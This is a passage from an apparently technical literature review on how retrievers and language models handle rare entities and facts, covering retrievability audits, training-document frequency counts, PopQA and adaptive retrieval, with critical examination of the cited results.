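Taghavi and colleagues sampled 7 million Wikidata records and kept those with an English Wikipedia article and at least one neighbour. A neighbour is another entity that has an article and shares a Wikidata statement with the first. For example, the neighbours of one St. Martin's Church include Romanesque architecture. The researchers represented each entity by the first paragraph of its article and used the neighbour's paragraph as the query, because a name alone can be ambiguous (there are many St. Martin's churches).

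For each neighbour, a program mixes the target's paragraph with 799 others, which belong to random entities with no direct Wikidata link to that neighbour. The retriever ranks all 800 paragraphs by similarity to the query. If the target's paragraph is among the first k, it counts as a hit.

retrieval probability score = number of neighbours that produce a hit / number of neighbours

An entity with ten neighbours that reaches the top 50 for two of them has a score of 2/10 = 0.2.

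With k = 50, a retriever that ranked at random would score 50/800 on average, or about 0.06. With a pool of 100 paragraphs it would score 0.5, which is why Taghavi and colleagues made the pool larger. Their results levelled off at about 400 paragraphs, and they chose 800 to be safe. Chance can still affect the scores of individual entities. For an entity with ten neighbours, random ranking would produce two or more hits about 13% of the time, so the 0.2 in the example is weak evidence that the retriever did better than chance. An entity with a single neighbour can only score 0 or 1. Averages over many entities are much more stable.

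### Scores for eight retrievers

Taghavi and colleagues report an average score of about 0.11 for Contriever at k = 50, less than twice the chance level, but their more detailed results imply 0.23. Their tests of ways to predict the score included a dummy predictor that always predicts zero, whose average error equals the average score. A second dummy that always predicts one gives the same answer. These results also show that 19% of entities scored between 0.33 and 0.66 and 6% scored higher. Even if every other entity scored zero, the average would be at least 0.10, so an average of 0.11 is barely possible for the same entities. Either the 0.11 and 0.23 figures come from different samples or one of them is wrong.

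The table uses the detailed results. The last column concerns the predictions discussed below.

| Retriever | Average score | Entities below 0.33 | Entities at 0.66 or above | Correlation of predicted and actual scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 0.23 | 75% | 6% | 0.66 |
| BGE-M3 | 0.25 | 73% | 8% | 0.68 |
| NV-Embed-v2 | 0.26 | 72% | 9% | 0.64 |
| Qwen3-Embedding | 0.28 | 68% | 11% | 0.78 |
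| GritLM-7B | 0.28 | 67% | 11% | 0.75 |
| Reason-Embed | 0.29 | 66% | 11% | 0.76 |
| Jina-v3 | 0.34 | 55% | 12% | 0.67 |
| ReasonIR-8B | 0.50 | 27% | 30% | 0.78 |

Most of the retrievers missed the target for about three-quarters of its neighbours. ReasonIR, a retriever trained for searches that require reasoning, missed it for half of them.

These averages are a poor guide to which retriever works best. GritLM scored slightly higher than NV-Embed in the audit, but less than half as high as NV-Embed on all three of the retrieval benchmarks that Taghavi and colleagues also used. Contriever came last in the audit but second on one of those benchmarks.

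### What a low score means

A user who asks "Where was Arve Furset born?" gives the retriever Furset's name. In the audit, the query might be a paragraph about jazz, and the retriever would have to find Furset through his connection with jazz. A retriever could fail at this and still find the answer to the user's question. Taghavi and colleagues also didn't test BM25, so the audit can't show whether word matching would have done better.

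Chang, Meng and Ganguly (2025), in *T-Retrievability*, object to the artificial queries in earlier retrievability studies, which were mostly one or two words sampled from the documents. They used about 101,000 real Bing queries and measured how unevenly retrievers spread their results over 8.8 million passages. The Gini coefficient they used is 0 if all passages are equally retrievable and approaches 1 if a few passages get nearly all the retrievals. BM25 was more uneven (0.47) than the dense retriever TCT-ColBERT (0.40). But when they grouped the queries into 5,000 topics and averaged the topics' coefficients, BM25 was slightly more even (0.288 against 0.297). Some passages are relevant to more queries than others, so an uneven distribution isn't necessarily a bias. The choice of queries can also change which retriever looks fairer.

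The same problem affects the links in Wikidata, because Taghavi and colleagues count neighbours linked by any property. Some links make it reasonable to expect the retriever to place two entities fairly close together, such as the link between a Romanesque church and Romanesque architecture. But Wikidata also links people to their given names and to the general record for "human". A Norwegian jazz musician is not a useful result for a search with a paragraph about the human species, so ranking him low is not an error, but it still lowers his score.

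Other features of the design make the test too easy. The program removes everything directly linked to the neighbour, so when the query is about jazz, the pool can't include musicians whose records list jazz as their genre. In a real search, these would be the hardest entities to rank Furset above. The mix-ups between similar names that hurt DPR on EntityQuestions will also be rare among 799 random entities. The pool is also small. The top 50 of 800 is the top 6.25%, which in a collection of 21 million passages would extend to about rank 1.3 million. The score is therefore better read as a rough measure of how well a retriever places an entity near related subjects than as the probability that a user will find the entity.

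Taghavi and colleagues also departed from normal use with retrievers that provide a separate vector for each token. They had these retrievers read the whole paragraph but averaged only the vectors for the entity's name, instead of representing the whole text. Some of the differences between retrievers may come from how well they work when used this way.

Requiring an English Wikipedia article is reasonable, since a retriever can't return a text that doesn't exist. However, this requirement removes most of the tail before the audit begins, as it did with RiDiC's rivers. The results don't show how retrievers handle people and places described only in other languages, or the suppliers in a company's private files.

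### Predicting the score before indexing

Measuring the score directly takes many searches for each entity. Taghavi and colleagues tried to predict it from the entity's embedding, the list of numbers that the retriever computes from the entity's paragraph. For each retriever, they trained small models on entities with known scores and tested them on other entities. The best model was usually a set of decision trees, but for Jina and ReasonIR it was a simple linear model. The predictions correlated with the actual scores at 0.64 to 0.78, so they accounted for 41% to 61% of the variation.

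This is a substantial result, but it is less useful for some retrievers than it sounds. For Contriever, the model put 79.5% of entities in the right band (below 0.33, 0.33 to 0.66, or above 0.66), but always guessing the lowest band would have been right 75.3% of the time. For ReasonIR, the model was right 67.4% of the time, compared with about 43% for always guessing the most common band.

Taghavi and colleagues take the predictability as evidence of "blind spots", regions of the embedding space that searches seldom reach. But an embedding also reflects an entity's type, and entities of the same type tend to have similar neighbours. If footballers have many neighbours that are poor queries, a model could learn to give footballers low scores without detecting any fault in the retriever. Comparing entities of the same type, with the same kinds of links, would help separate these explanations.

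### Adding background text

Taghavi and colleagues built a system called ARGUS to make low-scoring entities easier to find. Before a collection is searched, ARGUS picks out the names in each document and predicts a score for each name in context. For each name that scores below 0.3, it uses BM25 to find two Wikipedia opening paragraphs. It then either adds copies of the document, each with one of these paragraphs attached, or has a language model write a single copy with short descriptions after the names, such as "Swiss Catholic church in Zurich" after "St. Peter". The original document stays in the collection.

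They measured the effect with nDCG, short for normalised discounted cumulative gain:

DCG@k = sum over ranks i from 1 to k of relevance of result i / log₂(i + 1)

nDCG@k = DCG@k / the highest DCG@k that any ordering could achieve

If only one document is relevant, ranking it first gives an nDCG of 1, and ranking it third gives 0.5. Ranking it seventh gives an nDCG@5 of 0 and an nDCG@10 of 0.33. The scores below are multiplied by 100.

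Across the eight retrievers and three benchmarks, attaching paragraphs raised average nDCG@5 from about 13.5 by 3.4 points and average nDCG@10 from about 15.7 by 4.5 points. The average gain over both measures was about 4.0 points, compared with 2.2 for the copies written by a language model. Much of the improvement came from ImpliRet, which counts for a third of the average despite having only two tasks. nDCG@10 rose by 7.4 points on ImpliRet, compared with 4.3 on BRIGHT (ten tasks) and 1.8 on RAR-b (seven tasks).

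Adding background on the right names seems to matter. On three BRIGHT tasks, ReasonIR's nDCG@10 was 15.7 with no added text, 16.0 with unrelated paragraphs, 17.2 with background on randomly chosen names, 19.7 with background on every name, and 21.1 with background on low-scoring names only.

The same comparison for BGE-M3 is harder to believe. On BRIGHT as a whole, 95% of the names had predicted scores below the threshold, so ARGUS flagged nearly all of them, and a random choice of the same number of names would be almost the same set. The two choices should therefore have scored almost the same, unless the flagged share was much lower on the three tasks in this comparison. Yet the random choice scored 11.5 and ARGUS 13.9.

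Higher entity scores also do not consistently go with success in a real search. For five retrievers and six benchmark tasks, Taghavi and colleagues took the highest predicted score among the names in each relevant document. At k = 10, this score averaged higher for documents the retriever found than for those it missed in 20 of the 30 retriever-task combinations, and lower in the other 10.

### Whether the low scores come from obscurity

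Taghavi and colleagues write that retrievers have "a systematic tail problem", but they report no page views, training frequencies or other measure of popularity for their entities. They support the claim with earlier work, including the EntityQuestions finding that DPR's accuracy falls on rare entities. Scores vary widely in their data, but they don't show whether the low-scoring entities are the obscure ones. Some popular entities could even score lower than obscure ones, because a well-documented person has more links in Wikidata and many of those links may be remote.

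A retriever can also miss passages for reasons unrelated to fame. *HypRAG* (2026) examines "hubness", in which passages near the centre of the embedding space are close to everything and turn up for almost any query. In a test with 100,000 passages and 6,980 queries, 97.45% of the passages never appeared in any query's top ten under one way of computing the embeddings. At least 30% had to be left out, because 6,980 top-ten lists have only 69,800 places, but the rest reflects how the embeddings were arranged. *From Topology to Retrieval* (2025) likewise notes that a document's retrievability changes with the embedding model even when the queries stay the same.

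Zhang and colleagues provide better evidence about popularity. They sorted PopQA's questions by the frequency of their entities. Contriever's top-10 retrieval accuracy was 52.3% on long-tail entities and 80.0% on frequent ones. The figures were 53.9% and 82.4% for a BGE model, and 55.0% and 89.9% for NV-Embed. BM25 did better on long-tail entities, with 62.6% compared with 53.8% on frequent ones.

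Their training experiment suggests that the gap is partly caused by too little exposure to rare entities. RPDR, a version of Contriever with extra training on less popular entities, reached 74.5% on the long tail and 81.3% on frequent entities, cutting the gap from 27.7 points to 6.8. When the extra training questions covered entities of all popularity levels instead, a question-answering system that used the retriever did about as well on the long tail as with the original Contriever. Practice with the form of the questions therefore can't explain most of the improvement.

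A similar check on the audit would be fairly easy, because each entity has a Wikidata identifier that leads to its page views. When Yamada and colleagues tested KPR, which adds knowledge about entities to a dense retriever, they sorted the EntityQuestions entities into ten groups by number of Wikipedia links and found the largest gains over DPR among the rarer ones. *Beyond Questions* tested language models on 200 random entities from each of three popularity groups. Llama 4 Scout, a 2025 model, had a recall of only 6% to 8% in all three, so a system that does badly on randomly drawn entities may do no better on popular ones.

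## Counting how often a fact appears in the training text

Page views and link counts measure how well known Dante is, but a model can only say from memory where he was born if it has learned that fact. Kandpal and colleagues therefore estimated how many documents in a model's training text contained the fact behind each question. They released the study in 2022 and published it in 2023. The models they tested are now old, but later researchers have repeated parts of the study on newer ones.

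### How the count works

Kandpal and colleagues ran DBpedia Spotlight, an entity linker, over 2.1 terabytes of text, which took about three weeks on a machine with 128 processor cores. The text came from five collections, including the Pile, C4 (305 gigabytes of English web pages) and the English part of ROOTS, the training text of the open model BLOOM. For each entity, the program stored a list of the documents that mention it.

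Take the question "In what city was the poet Dante born?", for which the accepted answers are Florence, City of Florence and Italy. The program picks the most common entity among the answers, which is Florence, and then the entity in the question that appears with Florence most often, which is Dante. It compares the two lists of documents and counts the overlap:

relevant documents = number of documents that mention both the question's entity and the answer's entity

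Earlier work on T-REx, the collection behind EntityQuestions, found that a text mentioning both the subject and the object of a triple often states the triple as well. To measure how often, Kandpal and colleagues sampled 300 TriviaQA questions and read one document counted as relevant to each. They found that 33% of the documents contained enough information to answer the question, 27% contained some relevant information, and 40% contained none. One question asked for the New York building that a certain architect designed and that was the tallest brick building in the world in 1930. A document that named him as the designer of the Chrysler Building but didn't mention the record would count as partly relevant.

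A question with 300 relevant documents may therefore have only about 100 that answer it. This matters little for comparing questions if the share of documents that answer the question is similar at every frequency, because the results use a logarithmic scale, on which dividing every count by three shifts the curve without changing its shape. But common pairs might have a lower share, since pairs like Florence and Italy appear together for many reasons, and that would distort the curve. The audit gives only one figure for all frequencies, so it doesn't show whether the share varies.

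*From Data to Knowledge* (2025) uses a stricter rule and counts a fact only when both entities occur in the same sentence. This should remove many accidental matches, but it misses facts spread across sentences, as when an article introduces Dante in one sentence and names Florence in the next. Models may well learn from such passages, as *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) hypothesizes.

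The results leave out the extreme tail because DBpedia Spotlight often misses obscure entities, and Kandpal and colleagues dropped questions with a count of zero.

Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, show how much a filter of this kind can remove. They ran the same linker over the Pile and, from 14,672 Wikidata facts, kept only those whose subject the linker had found at least once under a name used in their questions. This left 2,112 facts, about 14%, even though every subject had a Wikipedia page that people had visited within the past year. The "rare" facts in such studies are therefore about entities that the linker recognised somewhere in the text, which leaves out many rarer facts.

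### Accuracy rises with the count

The largest BLOOM model, released in 2022 with 176 billion parameters, correctly answered about 25% of TriviaQA questions that had 10 relevant documents in its training text and more than 55% of those that had 10,000. Accuracy rose by about 10 points on average with each tenfold increase in documents. Each prompt began with four other questions and their answers as examples, and an answer counted as correct only if it exactly matched an accepted one.

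Model size also affected accuracy. On questions with more than 100,000 relevant documents, this model was over four times as accurate as the smallest BLOOM model, which has 560 million parameters. A small model can evidently fail to learn a fact even when its training text repeats it thousands of times. Kandpal and colleagues found the same pattern on Natural Questions and in the GPT-Neo and GPT-3 models, though they could only roughly estimate GPT-3's document counts by scaling up those from a 39-gigabyte public collection.

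Nishida and colleagues found the same relationship in newer models. They tested ten models with public training text, including OLMo 2 models from 2024 and 2025 with up to 32 billion parameters, and in all ten, accuracy rose with the number of times the linker had found the subject. An entity's total count under all its names mattered more than how often the name in its article title appeared, which added almost nothing once they controlled for the total. This supports linking entities instead of searching for strings. The name used in the question still affects the answer, though. Pythia-12B, a 2023 model, correctly gave David Guetta's occupation as DJ, but answered "actor" when the question used his pseudonym, Jack Back.

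Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, combined size and frequency in one formula. They asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics and used an automated system to check whether the references were real. For 16 open models with between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters, they fitted

quality = σ(α log₁₀ P + β log₁₀ S + γ)

P is the number of parameters, S is the number of scholarly works on the topic, and α, β and γ are constants fitted to the data. The sigmoid function σ turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. The formula explains 60% of the variation in quality. In a simpler linear version, a tenfold increase in works on a topic raised the score by about 0.08, and a tenfold increase in parameters within the Llama family raised it by about 0.22. S is a much cruder measure than a count of relevant documents, because it covers a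 whole topic and comes from a catalogue rather than the training text.

### Whether rare questions are simply harder

Kandpal and colleagues used human answers to test whether models do badly on rare facts because the questions are harder, rather than because the facts appear less often in the training text. They took Natural Questions items that five annotators had answered with the relevant Wikipedia text in front of them, and compared one annotator's answer with those of the other four. People did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, the opposite of the models' pattern. Kandpal and colleagues suggest this is because questions about rare facts tend to be simple, and because Wikipedia articles about rare entities tend to be short, which makes the answer easier to find.

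In an oracle setting, GPT-Neo models received a 300-word passage around the correct answer. Their accuracy rose sharply, especially for rare facts. With the passage, they were less accurate on questions with more relevant documents, as humans were.

Rare questions are therefore no harder to understand, and their answers are no harder to find in a passage. They could still be harder to answer from memory for reasons other than frequency. For example, a model that has never learned where someone was born can guess London and will sometimes be right, but it is unlikely to guess a small village. Ruling out such explanations requires changing the number of relevant documents while keeping the question the same.

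### Retraining without the relevant documents

Kandpal and colleagues trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model twice, first on all of C4 and then on a reduced version. To make the reduced version, they grouped TriviaQA questions by their number of relevant documents (1 to 10, 10 to 100 and so on), picked 100 questions from each group and deleted every document relevant to any of these few hundred questions. The deleted documents made up about 30% of C4.

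The second version of the model did much worse than the first on questions that originally had many relevant documents. Both versions answered the same questions, so the difficulty of the questions can't explain the loss. This is good evidence that the first version had learned the answers from those documents. On questions that originally had few relevant documents, both versions did poorly and their scores hardly differed. That result adds little evidence, because the first version had little accuracy to lose.

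The experiment doesn't fully separate the effect of deleting documents from the effect of shorter training. The second version had less training text, so it trained for 30% fewer steps, which made it slightly worse in general. Kandpal and colleagues tried to allow for this by examining only the questions whose documents they had deleted, but shorter training could have hurt those questions too. They needed a second comparison, either with questions whose documents were still in the corpus or with a model trained after 30% of the text had been removed at random.

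Later experiments included such comparisons. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, which examines whether facts learned in one language carry over to another, found that accuracy fell when the text containing the facts was removed but hardly changed when a similar amount of other text was removed. The size of the corpus therefore seems unlikely to explain much of the loss in the C4 experiment, although the two set-ups are quite different.

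In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) ran a more precise test on OLMo 2 models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. They looked for facts that a model began to answer correctly at a certain point in training, then retrained the model from an earlier checkpoint to that point with some of the documents swapped for unrelated ones.

When the researchers replaced the documents that mentioned both entities in a chosen fact, accuracy on the chosen facts fell. These documents made up 0.5% to 4.7% of the text in that stretch of training, and accuracy stayed 31 to 67 points above the score from always choosing the most common answer. When the researchers replaced every document that mentioned either entity, which was 17% to 44% of the text, the models did not learn the facts at all. Accuracy on other facts barely changed, so the replacements had not damaged the models in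 general. Models also learned facts sooner when the researchers moved documents with both entities to an earlier point in training.

Documents that mention both entities therefore cause learning, but a model can learn a fact without having recently read one. The model had also read earlier documents, which the swaps left in place, and it may piece a fact together from documents that each mention only one of the entities. The relevant-document count is best treated as a good proxy for what a model has read about a fact.

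### Rare facts about famous entities

Counting the documents that mention the question's entity, such as Dante, would be much easier than counting those that also mention the answer, such as Florence. Across all questions, accuracy rises with the number of documents that mention the question's entity, and also with the number that mention the answer. But when Kandpal and colleagues looked only at questions whose entity and answer appear together in fewer than five documents, neither count was related to accuracy. Common entities tend to appear alongside more of the other entities, so a high count for one entity usually comes with a high count for the pair. Models answer few of the questions about rare pairs correctly, which makes any relation harder to detect, so this result alone might not be convincing.

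Gottesman and colleagues compared how well five measures track accuracy on PopQA: page views for the subject and for the answer, the number of passages that mention each, and the number that mention both. The number that mention both tracked accuracy best. This held for their own models, which trained only on Wikipedia, and for OLMo-2-1B, Pythia-1.4B and SmolLM2-1.7B, which trained on much broader text. Their own models answered 7.4% of all PopQA questions but 66% of those whose subject and answer often appear together. The figures for Pythia-1.4B were 8.7% and 67%. The overall scores are so low because most PopQA questions are about rare facts.

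In *Retrieval Helps or Hurts?*, Maekawa, Iso and colleagues (2024) built WiTQA, a test set that distinguishes how popular an entity is from how common a fact about it is. They extracted subject-relation-object triples from Wikipedia and counted how often each subject occurred, both overall and with each relation. George H. W. Bush is at about the 90th percentile of subjects, but the combination of Bush and where he studied is only at the 42nd percentile of subject-relation pairs. The set has 14,837 questions, which they divided into four groups by splitting each count at its median.

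The 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answered more than 80% of the questions correctly when both counts were high but struggled when both were low. When only one count was low, they were right about as often as BM25's top passage contained the answer, or more often. Large models could therefore recall many uncommon facts about famous people and frequently repeated facts about obscure people.

In WiTQA, accuracy rose steadily with subject counts and with subject-relation counts, but not with page views. A subject's count is the sum of its counts for each relation, so the two rise together, and the result for subject counts doesn't show that counting entities is enough.

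Splitting a test set by page views mixes common and rare facts in every group. Suppose a model answers 55% of questions about common facts and 25% of questions about rare ones, regardless of how popular the entity is. If 80% of a test's head questions (those about popular entities) ask about common facts, the model's head accuracy would be 0.8 × 55 + 0.2 × 25 = 49%. If 20% do, it would be 31%. Both tests could cover the same entities, so page views alone could not explain the 18-point difference.

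The gap between head and tail scores is also hard to interpret. If a test asks for the birthplaces of famous people and the screenwriters of obscure films, the scores differ partly because the relations differ. Asking about the same relations in both groups reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because some famous people's birthplaces are mentioned often and others hardly ever. Both EntityQuestions and PopQA are affected. Maekawa and colleagues found that 62% of the questions in EntityQuestions and 65% of those in PopQA match no triple extracted from the opening sections of Wikipedia articles. Page views are still a reasonable guide to average accuracy when the training text isn't public, but a low tail score doesn't show whether a model lacks knowledge of the entity or only of the fact in question.

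### Frequency affects searching less than memory

A model that can search a collection of text depends less on what it has memorised. Kandpal and colleagues used BM25 to retrieve three Wikipedia paragraphs for each question in Natural Questions and gave them to GPT-Neo models. The models did better with the paragraphs than from memory at every level of fact frequency, and they improved most on rare facts.

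BM25 was still somewhat less likely to find the answer when a fact was rare in the training text, even though it is not trained on that text and its accuracy on EntityQuestions changed little with the popularity of the entity. The likely reason is that facts common on the web are also common in Wikipedia, and a retriever has more chances to find a fact that occurs in many Wikipedia paragraphs. Kandpal and colleagues ranked TriviaQA questions by their number of relevant documents in each collection, and the ranking for Wikipedia had correlations of 0.87 to 0.91 with the rankings for the other collections.

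Retrieval can be harder when the entity is famous. In WiTQA, the top passage was least likely to contain the answer when the subject was common but the fact was rare, with success rates below 60%. Thousands of passages mention George H. W. Bush, but few concern his education. For a question about where he studied, one search returned a passage about his presidential library, which is on the campus of Texas A&M University. By contrast, almost any passage that names an obscure novelist is likely to come from her own article.

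### A forecast of how large models would need to be

Kandpal and colleagues also considered whether models could learn rare facts without searching. They expected little from more training text. A collection five times as large, with facts in the same proportions, would multiply each count by five, which would add about 7 points at BLOOM's average rate of 10 points for each tenfold increase. More varied text might change the proportions, but the four collections other than Wikipedia were gathered in different ways, and their rankings still had correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 with each other. The researchers thought that training on the same text more times might work better.

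Larger models did help, and Kandpal and colleagues were more positive about this than *When Not to Trust Language Models*, which measured popularity by page views. They took items from Natural Questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents and fitted a straight line to the accuracy of the BLOOM models:

accuracy = a + b log₁₀ N

Here N is the number of parameters, and b is the number of points gained each time N grows tenfold. The line fitted very well, with an R² of 0.98. They extended it and estimated in 2022 that a BLOOM model would need more than 10¹⁸ (one quintillion) parameters to match people or a strong system trained for the task. Their introduction gives 10¹⁵ (one quadrillion) as an example of the size needed. They don't explain the difference, but they report that the required size varies with the models and the test set.

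A thousandfold discrepancy is less surprising than it sounds, because the estimate is extremely sensitive to the slope. Solving the equation for the size needed to reach a target accuracy gives

N = 10^((target − a) / b)

Suppose a model needs another 35 points. If each tenfold increase in size adds 5 points, the model must grow by a factor of 10⁷. If each adds 6 points, the factor is about 10^5.8, which is 15 times smaller. Besides being this sensitive to the slope, the estimate depends on the line staying straight far beyond the data. The BLOOM models covered a range of about 300 to 1 in size, and 10¹⁸ parameters is nearly 6 million times the size of the largest, so the excellent fit across those models is weak evidence that the trend continues that far.

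The S-shaped curve of Smith and colleagues suggests that the estimate was too high. It is nearly flat at low accuracy and steeper in the middle, so a line fitted to models with low accuracy on rare facts would underestimate the gains from further growth. However, Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, found that a straight line still worked well for 93 open models with up to 1.6 trillion parameters. The two results are compatible because Li's questions covered seven levels of obscurity, and the average of several S-shaped curves with different midpoints is close to a straight line. Newer models in Li's study scored no higher than older ones of the same size, within the margin of error.

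All of these estimates assume that a model that answers wrongly hasn't learned the fact. But in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95% to 98% of the facts tested but often failed to recall them.

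## PopQA: when searching helps a model and when it hurts

Developers rarely have a model's training text, so they can't count documents to decide whether the model should answer a question from memory or search first. They need a clue they can get from the question itself. In *When Not to Trust Language Models* (December 2022, final version 2023), Mallen and colleagues built PopQA to test two such clues: the page views of the entity in the question and the relation the question asks about.

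### Building the questions

PopQA contains 14,282 questions generated from Wikidata triples. They cover 16 relations, including occupation, place of birth, director and capital. Each relation has one handwritten template, such as "What is [E]'s occupation?" Every question comes with its subject's Wikidata identifier and monthly page views. An answer counts as correct if it contains any object that Wikidata lists for that subject and relation.

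A random sample of triples would have included few famous subjects, so Mallen and colleagues gave better-known names a higher chance. They counted how often each subject's names occurred in an 800-megabyte sample of C4, the collection of web pages, and kept a triple only if

f > exp(8R − 6)

where f is the count and R is a random number between 0 and 1. If f is a plain count, a name that occurs once gets in 75% of the time, and a name that occurs eight times or more always does. A name that doesn't occur at all never gets in, so PopQA lacks the most obscure entities. The sample is about 0.26% of C4. A name that occurs once in it would, at the same rate, occur about 380 times in the whole collection.

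This rule counts names rather than entities, so even a little-known film called *Black* easily meets it because the word is common. PopQA therefore probably has more subjects with ambiguous names than a random sample would, which makes searching harder.

### Answering from memory

Mallen and colleagues tested ten models: four from GPT-Neo, four from Meta's 2022 OPT family and two 2022 versions of GPT-3. The GPT-Neo and OPT prompts included 15 example question-answer pairs, one for each relation other than that of the question being tested. The GPT-3 prompts had no examples, to save money. The best GPT-3 version, davinci-003, answered 35% of the questions correctly, and the largest GPT-Neo model, with 20 billion parameters, answered 25%.

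Accuracy rose with page views for almost every relation, and the link was stronger in larger models. The correlation between the logarithm of page views and a correct answer was about 0.4 for davinci-003 and 0.1 for the smallest GPT-Neo model. On the 4,000 least popular questions, the GPT-Neo models with 6 billion and 20 billion parameters scored 15% and 16%, and davinci-003 scored 19%. Given the overall scores, the 20-billion-parameter model must have scored about 29% on the remaining questions and davinci-003 about 41%. Davinci-003 therefore led the 20-billion-parameter model by 3 points on the least popular questions and by about 13 on the rest.

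These levels are out of date. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did far better on the obscure actors in ShadowBench, although that is a different test.

Questions of the form "In what country is [E]?" were an exception to the popularity trend. Accuracy on them was high at every level of popularity, because a model can often guess a country from the look of a name. These guesses are sometimes wrong. For example, davinci-003 placed Pierre, South Dakota, in France. For relations with few possible answers, such as color, models often gave the most common one, such as red. Some names contain the answer. EntityQuestions, which Mallen and colleagues also used, has many questions about the capitals of obscure districts such as the canton of Marseille-Belsunce, whose capital is Marseille. On those questions, accuracy was high for the least and most popular subjects and lower in between.

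### Whether larger models learn the tail

Mallen and colleagues concluded that larger models mainly get better at remembering popular facts. Accuracy rose with model size for subjects with more than 10,000 monthly views but stayed fairly flat for the least popular ones. Kandpal and colleagues, who were working at the same time but measured something different, concluded that increasing model size helps greatly on the long tail.

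| | Mallen and colleagues | Kandpal and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What makes a question rare | Few page views for its subject | Fewer than 100 training documents that mention both its entity and its answer |
| Questions | The 4,000 least popular in PopQA | Natural Questions |
| Models | GPT-Neo (6 and 20 billion parameters) and GPT-3 | BLOOM, 0.56 to 176 billion parameters |
| Examples in the prompt | 15, but none for GPT-3 | 4 |
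| Finding | 15%, 16% and 19% correct | Accuracy rises in a straight line with the logarithm of size |

Much of the disagreement probably comes from how a rare question is defined. A question about an obscure fact about a president is rare by Kandpal and colleagues' count but popular by page views. Natural Questions is mostly about popular entities, so many of its rare questions are probably of this kind. Mallen and colleagues also found that larger models do better on popular subjects. Zhang and colleagues found that page views match only loosely with how often a name occurs in text.

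The choice of models also matters. The largest BLOOM model is about 300 times the size of the smallest, and all of them were trained on the same text. Mallen and colleagues' figures for the 4,000 least popular questions cover a size difference of about 30 times and compare GPT-3 with a different model family. GPT-3 was also given no examples of the expected answer format, which may have lowered its score.

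Guessing can also hide progress. Suppose every model can guess the answers to 10% of the tail questions. A model that scores 16% then knows about 7% of the remaining answers, and one that scores 19% knows 10%. The second model knows 50% more of these answers, but its score is only three points higher.

More recent results suggest size does help on subjects with few page views. Crespin, Suchanek and Holzenberger (2026), in *KARLA*, tested four Qwen3 models from 2025 on 1,399 PopQA questions about subjects with very few views. Answering from memory, the models scored 16.4% with 0.6 billion parameters, 22.3% with 1.7 billion, 23.4% with 4 billion and 27.3% with 8 billion. That is roughly 10 points for each tenfold increase in size, though all four models are fairly small. Even the largest was wrong almost three-quarters of the time. Kandpal and colleagues also thought a model would have to be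 impractically large to learn rare facts well, so both groups recommended retrieval.

### Adding one passage

To test retrieval, Mallen and colleagues searched a December 2018 copy of Wikipedia with BM25 or Contriever and put the top passage before the question. Retrieval helped a lot on obscure subjects. On the 4,000 least popular questions, a GPT-Neo model with only 2.7 billion parameters did better with Contriever than davinci-003 did without retrieval. Contriever was the better retriever overall, but BM25 did better on the least popular subjects, as it had on EntityQuestions.

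Dense retrievers can overcome this weakness with suitable training, as Zhang and colleagues showed with RPDR. Their method of selecting training questions helped much more on PopQA than on EntityQuestions. On PopQA's long tail, RPDR's top-10 retrieval accuracy was 74.5%, compared with 66.8% for a version trained on randomly chosen questions.

On questions about popular subjects, passages retrieved by BM25 or Contriever helped davinci-003 little or not at all and sometimes lowered its accuracy. To find out why, Mallen and colleagues sorted the questions by whether davinci-003 answered correctly from memory and whether it answered correctly with Contriever's passage.

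| From memory | With the passage | Share of questions | Passage contained the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 24% | 83% |
| Right | Wrong | 10% | 14% |
| Wrong | Right | 17% | 88% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 49% | 11% |

Retrieval corrected wrong answers for 17% of the questions and made correct answers wrong for 10%, a net gain of 7 points. Only 14% of the passages retrieved for that 10% contained the right answer.

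With the rows combined, the passage contained the answer for 42% of the questions, and on those it raised davinci-003's accuracy from about 51% to 84%. On the other 58%, it lowered accuracy from about 22% to 10%. A passage without the answer can only do harm on questions that the model would otherwise have got right. Without retrieval, davinci-003 was right far more often about popular subjects, so these passages could spoil more of its answers there.

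Many of the harmful passages were about the wrong entity. Asked who directed *Black*, davinci-003 correctly answered Sanjay Leela Bhansali from memory. Contriever then retrieved an article about Noel Black, an American director, and the model changed its answer to Noel Black. The model also correctly identified Michael Shelley as a singer-songwriter, but answered incorrectly when given an article about a mathematician with the same name. When the question was where the actor Zijah Sokolović was born, Contriever retrieved an article about Ali Sokol, a lung specialist, and davinci-003 gave Sokol's birthplace.

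Some of the spoiled answers were not really wrong. Asked who produced the film *The Faculty*, davinci-003 named Elizabeth Avellan and Robert Rodriguez from memory but only Avellan after reading a passage. She did produce the film, but the list of accepted answers evidently included only Rodriguez. The scoring can also give undeserved credit. For the question about Pierre, Contriever returned an article about an American basketball player called Pierre, and the model correctly answered "the United States" by coincidence.

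All these figures come from giving a 2022 model a single passage. A better retriever would reduce the harm, since most of it came from passages without the answer. However, Taghavi and colleagues argue that retrieval can't close the gap for tail entities as long as retrievers have trouble finding some of them.

### Adaptive Retrieval

Since searching helps with some questions and harms others, Mallen and colleagues built a system called Adaptive Retrieval, which searches only when the subject's page views are below a threshold. The threshold differs between relations because a model may know the countries of obscure towns but not the directors of obscure films. The procedure has four steps:

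1. Answer 75% of the questions both from memory and with retrieval.
2. For each relation, try every possible threshold. Below it, use the answers with retrieval, and above it, use the answers from memory.
3. Keep the threshold that gives the most correct answers.
4. Apply the thresholds to the other 25% of the questions. Repeat the whole procedure with 100 random splits and average the results.

Suppose there are 300 questions about film directors, with 100 each about obscure, middling and famous films. From memory, the model gets 20, 40 and 70 right. With retrieval, it gets 45, 50 and 55 right. Always searching gives 150 correct answers and never searching gives 130. Searching only for films below a popularity threshold, set between the middling and famous films, gives 45 + 50 + 70 = 165.

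The best version scored 46.5%, 5.3 points higher than any method that treated all questions alike. It used davinci-003 and combined Contriever with GenRead, in which the model writes its own background passage before answering. A system that always chose correctly between davinci-003's answer from memory and its answer with Contriever's passage would have scored 51% (24 + 10 + 17).

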